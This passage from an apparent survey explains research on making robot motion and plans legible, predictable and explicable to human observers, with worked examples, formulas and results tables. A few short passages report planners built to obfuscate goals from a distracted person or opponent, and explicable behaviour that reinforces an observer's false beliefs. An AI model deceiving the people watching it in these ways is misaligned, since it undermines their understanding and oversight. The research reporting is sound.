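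People expect a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, so the cost function C should include a penalty for coming too close. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, the legibility optimiser still moves the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because this makes it clearer which of the two goals the robot is heading for. The cap on cost limits this to some extent, because C includes the penalty.

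The optimiser may also miss the best movement, because the legibility score can have several local maxima, which are movements that no small change would improve. Dragan and Srinivasa often found that different starting movements led to different results. Starting from the most predictable movement is convenient, but the optimiser can then stop at a local maximum that is not the best movement.

### Dependence on the assumed cost

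Every number in the two-cup example depends on the observer expecting short paths. An observer might instead expect the arm to move sideways and forwards separately, a little like the person who thought HERB would move one joint at a time. The cost would then be the sideways distance plus the forward distance, which is 7 from the start to either cup.

For this observer, one unit of sideways travel gives the green cup a probability of 0.88. It also adds nothing to the total travel as this observer counts it, because the hand has to move three units sideways at some point anyway. The same movement is now both more legible than the direct one and perfectly predictable. So whether legibility conflicts with predictability in a given scene depends partly on the observer.

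This matters most for arms with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa had evidence that people expect a dot on a screen to move in straight lines. When they applied the squared-speed cost to the joint angles of a seven-joint arm, it produced sensible movements, much like those in two dimensions. They warn against reading too much into this result, because they didn't know what people find predictable in such an arm. A straight line in joint angles could look very odd on a robot that isn't built like a person.

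Dragan and Srinivasa propose that a robot could learn the cost function from an observer's demonstrations, by finding one under which the demonstrated movements are nearly optimal. In 2014, extending such methods to arms with many joints was still an open problem. Alternatively, people could get used to the robot, so that their expectations adapt to its cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa report that this familiarisation helped with the squared-speed cost but had severe limits, especially for less natural costs. They think a combination of the two approaches may be necessary.

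Even with a correct cost function, V_G still has to be computed for every possible goal. This is easy when the cost is squared speed and the space is open, but hard for a many-jointed arm among obstacles. Rough estimates may be good enough, because an error that affects every goal equally cancels in the posterior. A poor estimate of the cost of reaching each cup can therefore still give a good estimate of which cup looks more likely.

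In *SLOT-V* (2022), Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano object that researchers had usually designed observer models by hand. Such models may be adequate for studying how to generate movements, but too simple for complex surroundings. They propose learning the observer model from labelled examples instead, a method called supervised learning.

### Legibility as an adjustable style

Some recent systems generate movements with diffusion models instead of optimising each movement from scratch. These models learn from examples to turn random noise into a realistic movement by removing the noise in steps. Researchers can then treat legibility and predictability as styles, and select one by giving the model an additional input.

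Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a motion generator with an adjustable setting that runs from −1 for ambiguous movement, through 0 for predictable, to 1 for legible. They generated many curved paths to each goal and ranked them with a simplified observer model, in which the probability of a goal depends only on how close the hand is to each candidate goal. They used the ranks as the settings for training. One diffusion model draws a path for the chosen setting, and a second turns the path into actions.

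In simulated reaching, turning up the dial made the movements steadily more legible by the researchers' own measure. At a setting of 1, the generator's movements were about as legible as those of Legibility Diffuser, an earlier system that always tries to produce the most legible movement. On a measure based on distance from the wrong goal, the two scored 3.88 and 3.85 for one of the targets in three dimensions, compared with 3.05 for a standard diffusion model. All three systems reached the target every time.

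The dial doesn't quite match the theory, though. Dragan and Srinivasa define predictability as a separate quantity that depends on cost, whereas Shi and colleagues label a path as predictable if it ranks in the middle for legibility. A straight path may well rank there when the training paths bend to both sides of it, but so could a roundabout path.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) have the robot move legibly in ambiguous scenes and efficiently elsewhere, because the exaggeration that makes motion legible takes extra time and energy and is pointless if the goal is already obvious. To produce the two styles, they trained a standard diffusion model on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most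 efficient fifth.

They define a scene as ambiguous if, during an efficient movement, the posterior of the true goal doesn't exceed that of every rival by some threshold. After one unit of direct travel in the two-cup example, the true goal's posterior is about 0.69 and its rival's is about 0.31. The difference is about 0.39 before rounding, so a threshold of 0.5 would make the scene ambiguous. To save computation, the robot instead draws an ellipse between itself and the goal, and treats the scene as ambiguous if another possible goal falls inside.

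Jacquet Crétides and colleagues tested the system in simulation with an arm reaching for one of two blocks and a wheeled robot driving to one of two places. Their combined score rewards distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together, and short paths when the goals are far apart.

| Generator | Reaching, ambiguous | Reaching, clear | Driving, ambiguous | Driving, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
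| Standard diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The large advantage in clear scenes is partly a result of the scoring, which rewards the switch that the system makes. The separate scores are more informative. In ambiguous reaching, Legibility Diffuser kept farther from the wrong block than the style-conditioned system did (0.89 against 0.70), but its efficiency was 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the style-conditioned system and 0.67 for the standard model. The style-conditioned system therefore gave up some legibility but avoided much of the detour. It also ran on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to compute a movement, roughly as long as the standard model.

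These systems have no explicit limit on how inefficient a movement can be, but the training examples may limit it in practice. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues note that their system is unlikely to produce a movement more legible than those in its training data. If the demonstrations contain no large detours, the robot probably won't make any. The legibility measures themselves don't prevent detours, since the score for distance from the wrong goal keeps rising even when the hand is far outside the region where people could be expected to follow it. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Jacquet Crétides and colleagues have yet tested their movements on human observers, although both plan to.

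## Theory for plans: inferring the goal and inferring the next actions

A robot that lays a table or delivers the mail has to choose a sequence of separate actions as well as the path of its arm. People watching it still infer its goal from its actions and its actions from its goal. But the observer model is harder to build for whole tasks. Chakraborti and colleagues note in *Explicability?* that a planner can reasonably assume people expect a robot to take short paths, whereas people's expectations about how to do a task can differ vastly.

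### When the goal and the next action come apart

An office robot is about to fetch either coffee or the mail, and an observer considers the two equally likely. Both are along the corridor, so the robot has to leave the room first. The observer doesn't know its goal but can be sure of its next action. For a single action, the earlier formula for predicting behaviour becomes

P(next action) = Σ over goals of P(goal) × P(next action | goal)

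where every probability takes account of what the observer has already seen. The robot leaves the room whichever goal it has, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

An observer can also be sure of the goal but unsure of the next actions. For example, the observer may know that a robot on a grid is heading for the cell two to the right and two up. Each of the shortest routes consists of two moves right and two moves up, in any order, so there are 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 of them. If the observer considers these routes equally likely, the chance of predicting the whole route is one in six. The chance of predicting the first move is one in two, because three of the six routes begin with a move to the right.

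In the office, the true goal has probability 0.5 and the next action has probability 1. On the grid, these values are swapped. Which probability matters depends on what the observer has to do. A colleague standing in the doorway only needs to know that the robot is about to come through, but someone who would otherwise get the coffee needs to know the goal.

### Legibility, predictability and explicability

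Chakraborti and colleagues sorted the planning literature by what the observer is unsure about. A legible plan reduces ambiguity over the robot's possible goals. A predictable plan reduces ambiguity over the possible plans for a goal the observer already knows. Explicability also assumes a known goal, and measures how closely the plan matches what the observer expected.

In the simplest case, the robot measures legibility by counting the goals that its actions so far could still lead to, and predictability by counting the ways it could complete the plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* makes the predictability score inversely proportional to the number of possible completions. The robot on the grid starts with six possible routes and a score of 1/6. Moving right leaves three routes and raises the score to 1/3, and moving right again leaves only one route, for a score of 1.

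The count depends on which completions the observer considers plausible. Someone who expects optimal behaviour counts only the six shortest routes, but someone who thinks the robot might wander counts many more. Most of the work Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed assumed a perfectly rational observer. They suggest that a more realistic observer might look only a limited number of steps ahead.

Explicability requires a distance between the robot's plan and the closest plan that the observer expected. If the observer expects the cheapest plan, this can be the extra cost. Another option is to compare the sets of actions in the two plans:

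action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

If someone expects the robot to boil water, add a tea bag and pour, and it does all this and then adds salt, the plans share three of the four actions and the distance is 0.25. This measure ignores order, so a robot that did only the three expected actions but poured the water before boiling it would have a distance of 0. The book therefore also describes distances based on the states that the plans pass through and on how one action makes the next possible, and it proposes using people's ratings to learn how to combine the distances.

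*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) instead used a model learned from the labels people gave to the robot's actions. It assumed that people understand an action if they can say which part of the task it belongs to. Improving a plan's predictability in this sense also improved its explicability. Chakraborti and colleagues object that the approach arguably conflates the two, because someone can label every action in a plan without having expected that plan. You might recognise that a robot is washing the glasses and still be surprised that it didn't start with the plates.

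### The grid examples

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the measures on small grids where the robot can't move backwards. The first grid has three possible goals. One plan isn't legible because all three goals remain likely during its opening moves. Another plan makes the goal clear with its first move.

On the second grid, the observer knows the goal, which lies straight ahead. The robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so it takes a longer route. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. But after the first step of the detour, there is only one likely way to finish it, so the rest of the plan is easy to predict.

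The third grid also has a known goal, but several plans are optimal, so all of them are explicable to someone who expects an optimal plan. Two of these plans are unpredictable because they begin with the same move, and the observer can't tell which one the robot is following until it has taken a second step. Another optimal plan is predictable because it begins with a different move, after which only one completion is possible.

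Before the robot moves, a predictable plan must be explicable, because the observer can only predict a complete plan by expecting it. The detour on the second grid becomes predictable only because its first step rules out every plan the observer had expected.

### During and after the plan

The detour is predictable while the robot is carrying it out but inexplicable once it is over. Planning researchers call judgement during execution "online" and judgement of the whole plan "offline". If the observer can see everything, predictability has little meaning offline, because there are no actions left to predict. Legibility is also most useful online, since the final state usually reveals the goal. Goals can overlap, though, so a cleared table might mean that the robot was tidying up or about to lay the table for dinner.

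Explicability applies in both settings, but it can rise or fall with each new action. The book gives the example of a self-driving car parking on its left. It turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers expect the first two actions, but the last one makes the plan as a whole less explicable. A later action can also make a plan more explicable. A robot that carries an empty tray to the table may look odd until it starts loading glasses. A planner that always extends the most explicable prefix can therefore miss the most explicable plan, so the book describes a search that finds a first plan and then keeps looking for better ones within a limit on plan cost.

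In an intermediate setting, the observer judges the robot only after its first *k* actions. The robot's early actions can then be arbitrarily strange without penalty, as long as its behaviour makes sense by step *k*.

These measures all concern a single encounter. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicability will matter less as people get used to a robot's quirks. Legibility and predictability should remain useful, because even someone who understands a robot perfectly may not know which goal it is pursuing on a given day or in what order it will do things.

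### Beginnings that give away the rest

On the grid with six routes, the robot can make its route clear by starting with two moves to the right. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, turned this idea into a planning method. They define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions correctly infers all the others:

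P_t = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first *t* actions)

When *t* = 0, t-predictability is ordinary predictability. For larger values of *t*, the robot chooses its whole sequence of actions so that an observer who has seen the first *t* can infer the rest. A legible robot has a fixed goal to convey and can change only how it reaches that goal. Fisac and colleagues use the example of a household robot helping with dinner to show why people need both legibility and t-predictability. When the robot picks up a knife, legible behaviour lets you infer that it will slice vegetables, and t-predictable behaviour lets you infer the order in which it will slice them.

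Fisac and colleagues assume noisy rationality, which gives

P_t = exp(−β × cost of the actual remainder) / Σ over possible remainders of exp(−β × cost)

In an invented example, an efficient first action leaves three possible ways to complete the plan, with costs of 10, 10.5 and 13. With β = 1, the observer gives the lowest-cost one a probability of 60%. A less efficient first action leaves three ways with costs of 12, 15 and 15.5, and the observer gives the lowest-cost one a probability of 93%. The less efficient action makes the rest of the plan easier to predict, even though the rest has a higher cost, because the gap between the best option and the others is wider.

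The cost of the first *t* actions cancels out of the formula, just as the cost of the observed movement does when an observer infers an arm's goal. A *t*-predictable robot may therefore begin very inefficiently. The inefficiency is bounded because Fisac and colleagues consider only plans up to a fixed length, but a robot with a long time limit would probably need a separate limit on cost.

Their main example is a robot that has to visit five targets in any order. The shortest route begins with target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 remains unclear, so an observer can be confident about the next action and still be unable to predict the rest of the plan. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure that it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5. The shortest route may be better for a person who only has to keep out of the robot's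 way for the next few seconds, but someone who has to beat the robot to the fourth target needs the route that starts with target 1.

The choice of *t* matters for a similar reason. In Fisac and colleagues' theoretical scores, the plan made for a given *t* was the most predictable when the observer had seen exactly *t* actions. The first action of a plan made for *t* = 2 can look irrational, and it helps an observer less if they have seen only that action. Fisac and colleagues expect a weighted combination of several values of *t* to work best in practice.

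The sum over possible remainders takes a lot of computation because the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four remaining targets to 362,880 for nine. Inefficient remainders contribute very little to the sum, so Fisac and colleagues include only the most efficient ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut led to the same plan as the full sum 242 times for *t* = 1 and 263 times for *t* = 2. Where the plans differed, the shortcut's plan was on average 99% as predictable as the best.

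They also derive a version for continuous movement. The robot should steer towards a point from which the best route to the goal is much better than any other. If it can go through either of two passages, it should take the narrower one, because its path can vary less there.

### Conveying the goal before pursuing it

Legibility for robot arms requires the robot to reveal its goal while pursuing it. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement to do both at once. The robot first acts to convey its goal, even if this takes it further from the goal, and can then switch to an ordinary planner.

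In one of their examples, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either BASH or HABS, and its goal is BASH. The most efficient first step for both words is to put H on the table, so an observer can't infer the goal from it. The robot picks up S instead, because this is an efficient first step only for BASH. It then builds ASH on top of the B. This makes the goal clear, although the robot can't complete BASH without taking the stack apart, since B is at the bottom. If the observer may still be in doubt, the robot can take A off and put it back on. MacNally and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which an adult with full hands repeatedly bumped into a closed cupboard so that a toddler would realise that the adult wanted to put something inside.

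The planner includes the observer's beliefs in the state of the world and searches for actions that make the observer more certain of the true goal. It stops when the true goal's probability exceeds every other goal's by at least 1/n, where n is the number of goals. With two goals, the lead must be at least 0.5, so the true goal needs a probability of at least 0.75.

MacNally and colleagues compared this planner with an ordinary one in nine simulated domains, using three kinds of simulated observer. Two use plan costs. One of these rules out any goal for which the observed actions are not part of an optimal plan, and the other applies a softer rule based on noisy rationality. The third observer looks for landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include.

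With the cost-based observers, the transparent planner conveyed the goal in fewer actions than the ordinary planner in about three quarters of the problems, and most of the rest were ties. In a package delivery domain, it needed on average 44% as many actions as the ordinary planner with the softer observer and 37% as many with the strict one. With the landmark observer, it had no advantage in most domains and was clearly worse in several. In a planetary rover domain, it took 78% more actions.

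The transparent planner chose its actions for a cost-based observer, and MacNally and colleagues acknowledge that it overfits to such observers. An observer that looks for landmarks doesn't count extra stacking and unstacking as evidence for the goal, since no plan for the goal requires it. The experiment had no human observers, so it can't show which of the three observers is most like a person. It does show that the same behaviour can be more transparent than ordinary planning to one observer and less transparent to another.

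### Observers who see only part of the plan

People are often in another room, looking away or too far off to see what the robot is holding. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, model this limited view by giving the observer a signal after each action. Several actions can produce the same signal, so the observer may know that the robot has lifted a block from the table without knowing which block. The observer keeps track of every state consistent with the signals so far.

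They call a plan j-legible if at most *j* of the possible goals are consistent with the observer's final belief. Suppose a robot can build a chair from a seat, a back and legs, or a table from a surface and legs, and the observer can see what kind of part it is holding. If its goal is the chair, it should start with the seat or the back, because legs could belong to a chair or a table. In this setting, legibility is useful even offline, because someone who has seen only the signals may still not know what the robot has built.

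Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated this with a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) that had to add sugar to a cup. It had a labelled container of salt and an unlabelled container of sugar, and a labelled container of sugar stood on another table. In the legible plan, the robot asks a person to pass the labelled sugar, which gets the person's attention and makes it clear what goes into the cup. In a second plan, the robot hides the ingredient by asking the person to stir something and using the unlabelled container while they are distracted.

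The same method can therefore produce legible or obfuscated behaviour, depending on whether the planner keeps the number of possible goals low or high. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extends the method to two observers with different views of the robot, so that one plan reveals the goal to a teammate and hides it from an opponent.

Kulkarni and colleagues also define "plan legibility", for an observer who knows the goal and has to infer the next actions. In the terms used here, this is a kind of predictability. Their definition requires the signals to fit at least *m* plans that all lie within a set distance of one another. The observer may not be able to identify the exact plan, but won't be far wrong about the details. For example, if every remaining plan has the robot adding flour and sugar to the same bowl, it may not matter much which goes in first.

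This kind of planning takes a lot of computation, because the robot must track sets of states instead of single states. In a blocks domain with five possible goals, of which at most three could remain open, problems took more than three minutes on average, and 3 of 15 had no solution. The model of the observer is also rather crude. It counts a goal as possible if any sequence of actions, however absurd, could lead to it, so it doesn't distinguish a barely possible goal from a likely one.

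### When the observer may be wrong about everything

The legibility measures described so far assume that the robot's goal is on the observer's list of possible goals. Sreedharan and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020 and combined legibility, predictability and explicability in one Bayesian model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues developed this model further in 2021 in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*.

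The observer in this framework considers several models of the robot. A model includes its goal, its abilities and its costs. One additional model stands for the possibility that none of the others is right, perhaps because the robot has broken down or is doing something the observer never thought of. This unknown model gives every behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the robot were acting at random. When the robot has shown part of its plan, the scores are:

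Explicability = 1 − P(unknown | prefix)

Legibility = P(true goal | prefix), counting only the known models

Predictability = Σ over models of P(actual remainder | prefix, model) × P(model | prefix)

Behaviour is explicable if the observer can make sense of it with at least one model they know, even a wrong one. It is legible if the observer makes sense of it with the right goal.

Their example is an office robot that can move down, left or right and never returns to a cell. A floor manager thinks it is fetching either coffee or the mail, and it is in fact fetching coffee. Suppose the manager's priors are 0.45 for coffee, 0.45 for mail and 0.10 for the unknown model. The robot then takes a long detour that makes the mail impossible to reach. The likelihood of this prefix is 0.004 for coffee, 0 for mail and 0.02 for the unknown model.

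Without the unknown model, coffee is the only explanation left, so its probability is 1. With the unknown model, it is

P(coffee | prefix) = (0.45 × 0.004) / (0.45 × 0.004 + 0.10 × 0.02) = 0.0018 / 0.0038 ≈ 0.47

The manager now finds it slightly more likely that something unforeseen is happening. The table compares this prefix with three others, modelled on those in the paper. The likelihoods are invented, and the unknown model has a likelihood of 0.02 in every row.

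| First part of the route | Likelihood for coffee | Likelihood for mail | P(coffee) without the unknown model | P(coffee) with it | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Efficient for coffee only | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Equally inefficient for both | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Long detour that rules out the mail | 0.004 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

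A planner that ignores the unknown model would choose the long detour, the only route that completely rules out the mail. With the unknown model, the efficient route to the coffee is much more legible. Extreme detours no longer improve legibility, even without a limit on how inefficient a route can be, so the unknown model partly replaces the trust region used in the theory of movement.

However, the result depends heavily on the prior. If the manager gave the unknown model a probability of only 0.01 and split the rest equally, they would still give coffee a probability of about 91% after the detour. Someone who trusts the robot completely would accept behaviour that makes a more sceptical person suspect a fault. To use the framework, a robot would need to know how sceptical its observer is.

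Legibility can never exceed explicability in this framework, because the true goal's probability is part of the total for all the known models. An inexplicable plan is therefore also illegible. The first row of the table shows that a plan can be explicable without being legible. The manager isn't at all surprised by a route that suits both goals, but can't tell which goal the robot has.

Predictability is less closely tied to explicability and legibility. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a prefix that is neither explicable nor legible but leaves the robot with an obvious continuation, straight down the corridor. In the third row of the table, suppose that a robot with either known goal would certainly continue this way, and that the unknown model gives five possible continuations equal probability. Predictability is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.71. This is higher than the explicability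 score, but it would be 1 without the unknown model. A robot that behaves strangely enough also becomes harder to predict, because the observer stops relying on the known models.

The Bayesian framework also makes a plan's explicability depend on the other available plans, whereas the older definition considers only its distance from the expected plan. Suppose the observer expects a plan that costs 5, and the robot follows one that costs 7. With β = 1 and no other plans, the robot's plan has a likelihood of 0.12. If there are also three plans that cost 5.5, its likelihood falls to about 0.05. Its explicability falls too, provided that the unknown model's likelihood stays the same. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that the observer should be more surprised because the robot has passed over more good options. They tested this and two other consequences of the framework with people.

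The earlier measures are special cases of this framework. If there is one known model besides the unknown one, and the observer judges only the complete plan, the framework gives the older kind of explicability, based on extra cost. If the unknown model has a prior of zero, the framework gives Dragan's legibility. If, in addition, the only known model is the correct one, it gives the predictability of Fisac and colleagues. Each definition excluded the uncertainty that the others were about, so researchers could study the measures separately for years without running into conflicts.

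Behaviour can be explicable and still mislead people. If the robot's real model isn't one the observer has considered, the robot can stay explicable by acting as if one of the observer's models were true. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. It makes the interaction smoother, but it reinforces a false belief about the robot. Legible behaviour and explanations, by contrast, give the observer accurate information about the robot's model.

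### Different models of the same task

Even an observer who has the right list of goals may understand the task differently from the robot. Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that searches a dangerous building, such as a laboratory full of toxic gas, while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that aren't on the commander's map. The commander may think any room could be the robot's destination.

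The robot's most efficient route depends on the obstacles, but the commander interprets its movements using a map that doesn't show them. The robot therefore scores its plans using its estimate of the commander's map. In the example, it picks a route that stays away from the other rooms, even though that route crosses some of the obstacles and is less efficient.

Persiani and Hellström use existing planning software to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. For each plan, the robot calculates the average legibility of its steps in the observer's model, then subtracts a weight multiplied by the plan's cost in the robot's own model. It chooses the plan with the highest result. The method assumes that every plan has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model.

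Persiani and Hellström tested this in nine standard planning domains. With no weight on cost, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the optimal ones, but 2.09 times as long. A small weight on cost (0.01) reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one (0.1) almost eliminated both the gain and the extra length. The results varied widely between domains. When the observer saw everything, plans for moving around a campus became 1.32 times as legible with only 10% more length, while plans in the blocks domain became 2.44 times as legible but more than six times as long. In a domain about detecting intruders, legibility didn't improve at all.

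They also simulated observers who missed a random share of the actions or their details. With 80% missing, the gain in a delivery domain fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while in the intruder domain it rose from 0 to 1.16. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is hard to predict how much legibility a robot can gain in a new domain. The simulated observers all had less information than the robot, but none had a different map or a mistaken idea of what the robot's actions do, so the results don't show how well the method would work for the commander in the rescue example.

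## Theory and simulation for policies: being distinguishable from the alternatives

A robot that keeps an office clean all day never reaches a final goal. It follows a policy, such as cleaning busy corridors more often than quiet ones, and a person watching may want to know which policy it is following. Persiani and Hellström's definition of a legible policy, one that an observer can distinguish from a set of others, applies here. The observer considers several policies the robot might have, and the robot acts so that the true one seems more probable to the observer.

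Measures that depend on goals don't work for the cleaning robot, which has no goal to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, for example, requires the least cost of reaching each goal. Persiani and Hellström mention two earlier methods for legible behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. Both methods apply only to policies that pursue a goal, and both require someone to specify the distance between any two states. That distance is easy to define for an arm moving through space, but hard to define between states such as a flat battery and a full bin.

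A definition in terms of policies requires only the probability of each action under each policy. It also covers goals, since reaching for the green cup and reaching for the red cup are different policies.

### Adding legibility to the value of an action

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate Q, the total reward that a robot can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. A robot that ignores the observer takes the action with the highest Q. Persiani and Hellström subtract a penalty from Q for actions that suggest the wrong policy to the observer.

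The penalty measures how far the observer's beliefs are from the truth. The robot knows its own policy, so it gives that policy a probability of 1 and all the others 0. The observer has a posterior for each policy after seeing the robot's action. Persiani and Hellström compare the two using cross-entropy, a standard measure from information theory. Because the robot is certain, the cross-entropy reduces to a single term:

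penalty = −log P(own policy | action, state)

This is zero if the observer is sure of the right policy, and it grows without limit as the probability of that policy approaches zero. By Bayes' rule, it equals

−log P(action | own policy, state) + log (average of P(action | policy, state) over the observer's policies) − log P(own policy)

The last term is the same for every action. The penalty is therefore small for actions that are likely under the robot's own policy and unlikely, on average, under the policies that the observer is considering. Multiplying the penalty by a weight *a* and subtracting it from Q gives the rule:

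Q_leg = Q + *a* × log P(own policy | action, state)

Suppose the cleaning robot comes to a junction. Turning left has a value of 1.0, and turning right has a value of 0.7. The robot's own policy turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The observer thinks it might instead have a rival policy, which turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. With equal priors, the posteriors are

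P(own policy | left) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4

P(own policy | right) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

The robot's own policy usually turns left, but a left turn is still evidence for the rival, because the rival turns left even more often. With natural logarithms, the new values are

Q_leg(left) = 1.0 + *a* × log 0.4 ≈ 1.0 − 0.92*a*

Q_leg(right) = 0.7 + *a* × log 0.8 ≈ 0.7 − 0.22*a*

Turning right lowers the robot's value by 0.3 and reduces its penalty by 0.69*a*, so it switches to the right turn once *a* exceeds about 0.43. At *a* = 1, the right turn scores 0.48 and the left turn 0.08. If the rival policy rarely turned left, the left turn would already be good evidence and the robot would have no reason to switch.

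The rule treats each action as if it were the first the observer had seen. A person who remembers two right turns at similar junctions would already assign the true policy a 94% probability, but the robot would still give up 0.3 in value at the third junction to make its policy clear.

The rule has the advantage of working on policies the robot has already learned. Persiani's thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), describes it as a wrapper around an existing system. The earlier methods built the observer into the training, so the robot had to train again whenever the goals or surroundings changed. With the wrapper, a designer can change the observer model without changing the learned values.

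### A grid and a coloured tunnel

Persiani and Hellström first tried the rule on an empty seven-by-seven grid with possible goals at three corners. They trained one policy for each goal. The ordinary policies headed for a wall next to the goal and followed it to the corner, but some walls lead to two of the possible goals. With *a* = 1, the robot chose a wall that made its goal clear. For one of the goals, it went through the middle of the grid to stay away from the other two.

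Persiani and Hellström's second simulation had no goals. An agent travelled along a tunnel 200 cells long and 12 wide, could see 20 cells ahead, and chose at each step whether to move up, move down or stay in its row. It gained 1 point for each cell of its own colour and lost 10 points if it hit an obstacle, which also ended the run. Other colours had no effect on it. The agent learned from 30,000 random tunnels with a single colour. They then tested it in 200 tunnels with four colours, where the observer had to work out which colour it was seeking.

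| Weight on legibility (*a*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own colour collected (share of maximum) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Other colours crossed (share of maximum) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Tunnels finished without a collision | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Observer's average probability for the true policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

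The agent learned nothing about avoiding other colours during training, but it began to steer around them because crossing them would have been evidence for the other policies. An observer guessing blindly among the four policies would give each a probability of 0.25. On average, seeing a single action raised the probability of the true policy to only 0.30 for the ordinary agent and to about 0.5 for the most legible one. An observer who combined many steps could be much surer than these averages suggest.

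Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent's performance drops noticeably only when the weight is high. This is fair for the reward, which fell from 0.80 to 0.75, but the rise in collisions is more worrying, from about 1% of tunnels to 5% at the smallest weight and 13% at the largest. In some layouts with a high weight, the agent avoided the other colour so strongly that it never reached its own, even with no obstacle in the way.

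Someone therefore has to choose the weight carefully. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues similarly criticise Legibility Diffuser, the motion generator described earlier, because users have to tune its weights by hand.

### Planning with the observer's beliefs

A more thorough method tracks what the observer believes. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, wanted legible behaviour when the robot's actions can fail, a case earlier planners couldn't handle. They started from a Markov decision problem (MDP), the standard model for choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. An MDP specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each outcome, and the reward for each action.

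Each state in their legible MDP combines the state of the world with the observer's current probability for each goal. After every action, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities, assuming the robot is noisily rational. The reward is minus the distance between the probabilities and certainty about the true goal. With two goals, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 when the observer gives the true goal a 60% probability, and 0.14 at 90%. The robot therefore earns the most reward by informing the observer early.

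Their example resembles the BASH and HABS puzzle, except that a block falls on the table one time in ten when the robot puts it down. The robot's goal is to spell ARMS, and the only other possible word is RAMS. Taking S off the stack is an efficient first move for both words, so the maximally legible policy first puts R on top of A instead, which makes RAMS harder to build.

Miura and Zilberstein point out that a maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily bad at the task. In another example, a car approaching a junction speeds up to show an oncoming driver that it won't give way. If it optimises only for legibility, it may not brake when the car in front slows down. They therefore limit how much value the robot may give up at each step. In the earlier cleaning robot example, a limit of 0.2 would force the robot to turn left at the junction, and a limit of 0.3 would also permit the right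 turn. These losses can add up, so ten steps that each give up 0.3 could lose 3 in total.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The same arrangement of blocks counts as a different state whenever the observer's beliefs differ, and those beliefs depend on everything the robot has done so far. With three possible actions at each step, ten steps allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 action sequences.

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) generalises the legible MDP to the observer-aware MDP and analyses how hard the general version is to solve. In an observer-aware MDP, the reward can depend on the observer's beliefs in any way the designer chooses, so the same framework can produce legible, explicable or deceptive behaviour. The observer may be unsure about the robot's abilities as well as its goal. For example, if people doubt that a robot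 can handle an oddly shaped block, it can pick the block up and put it down again to show them that it can.

They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the observer uses Bayes' rule and the robot plans a limited number of steps ahead. A computer can therefore solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, but no known method is fast in every case. In the proof, each action changes the observer's beliefs in a way that records the robot's choice, so the final reward can depend on whether choices made far apart are consistent. The problem remains NP-hard even if nothing is random and the robot's policy can depend only on the current state.

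The difficulty also appeared in small simulations. An exact solver limited to 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory failed on a legibility problem in a simple maze, and on one in which a self-driving car had to show a pedestrian that it was aware of them. An approximate method, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except one where the ordinary policy was already optimal. The most legible behaviour for the car was to brake immediately and come to a complete stop.

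All of this depends on the strong assumptions that the observer only watches, sees everything the robot does, and reasons in a way the robot knows in advance. But a real pedestrian may react to a car, for example by stepping into the road because it has slowed down. Miura and Zilberstein think it is acceptable to ignore such reactions when planning, because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian anyway.

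### A cheaper reward for legibility

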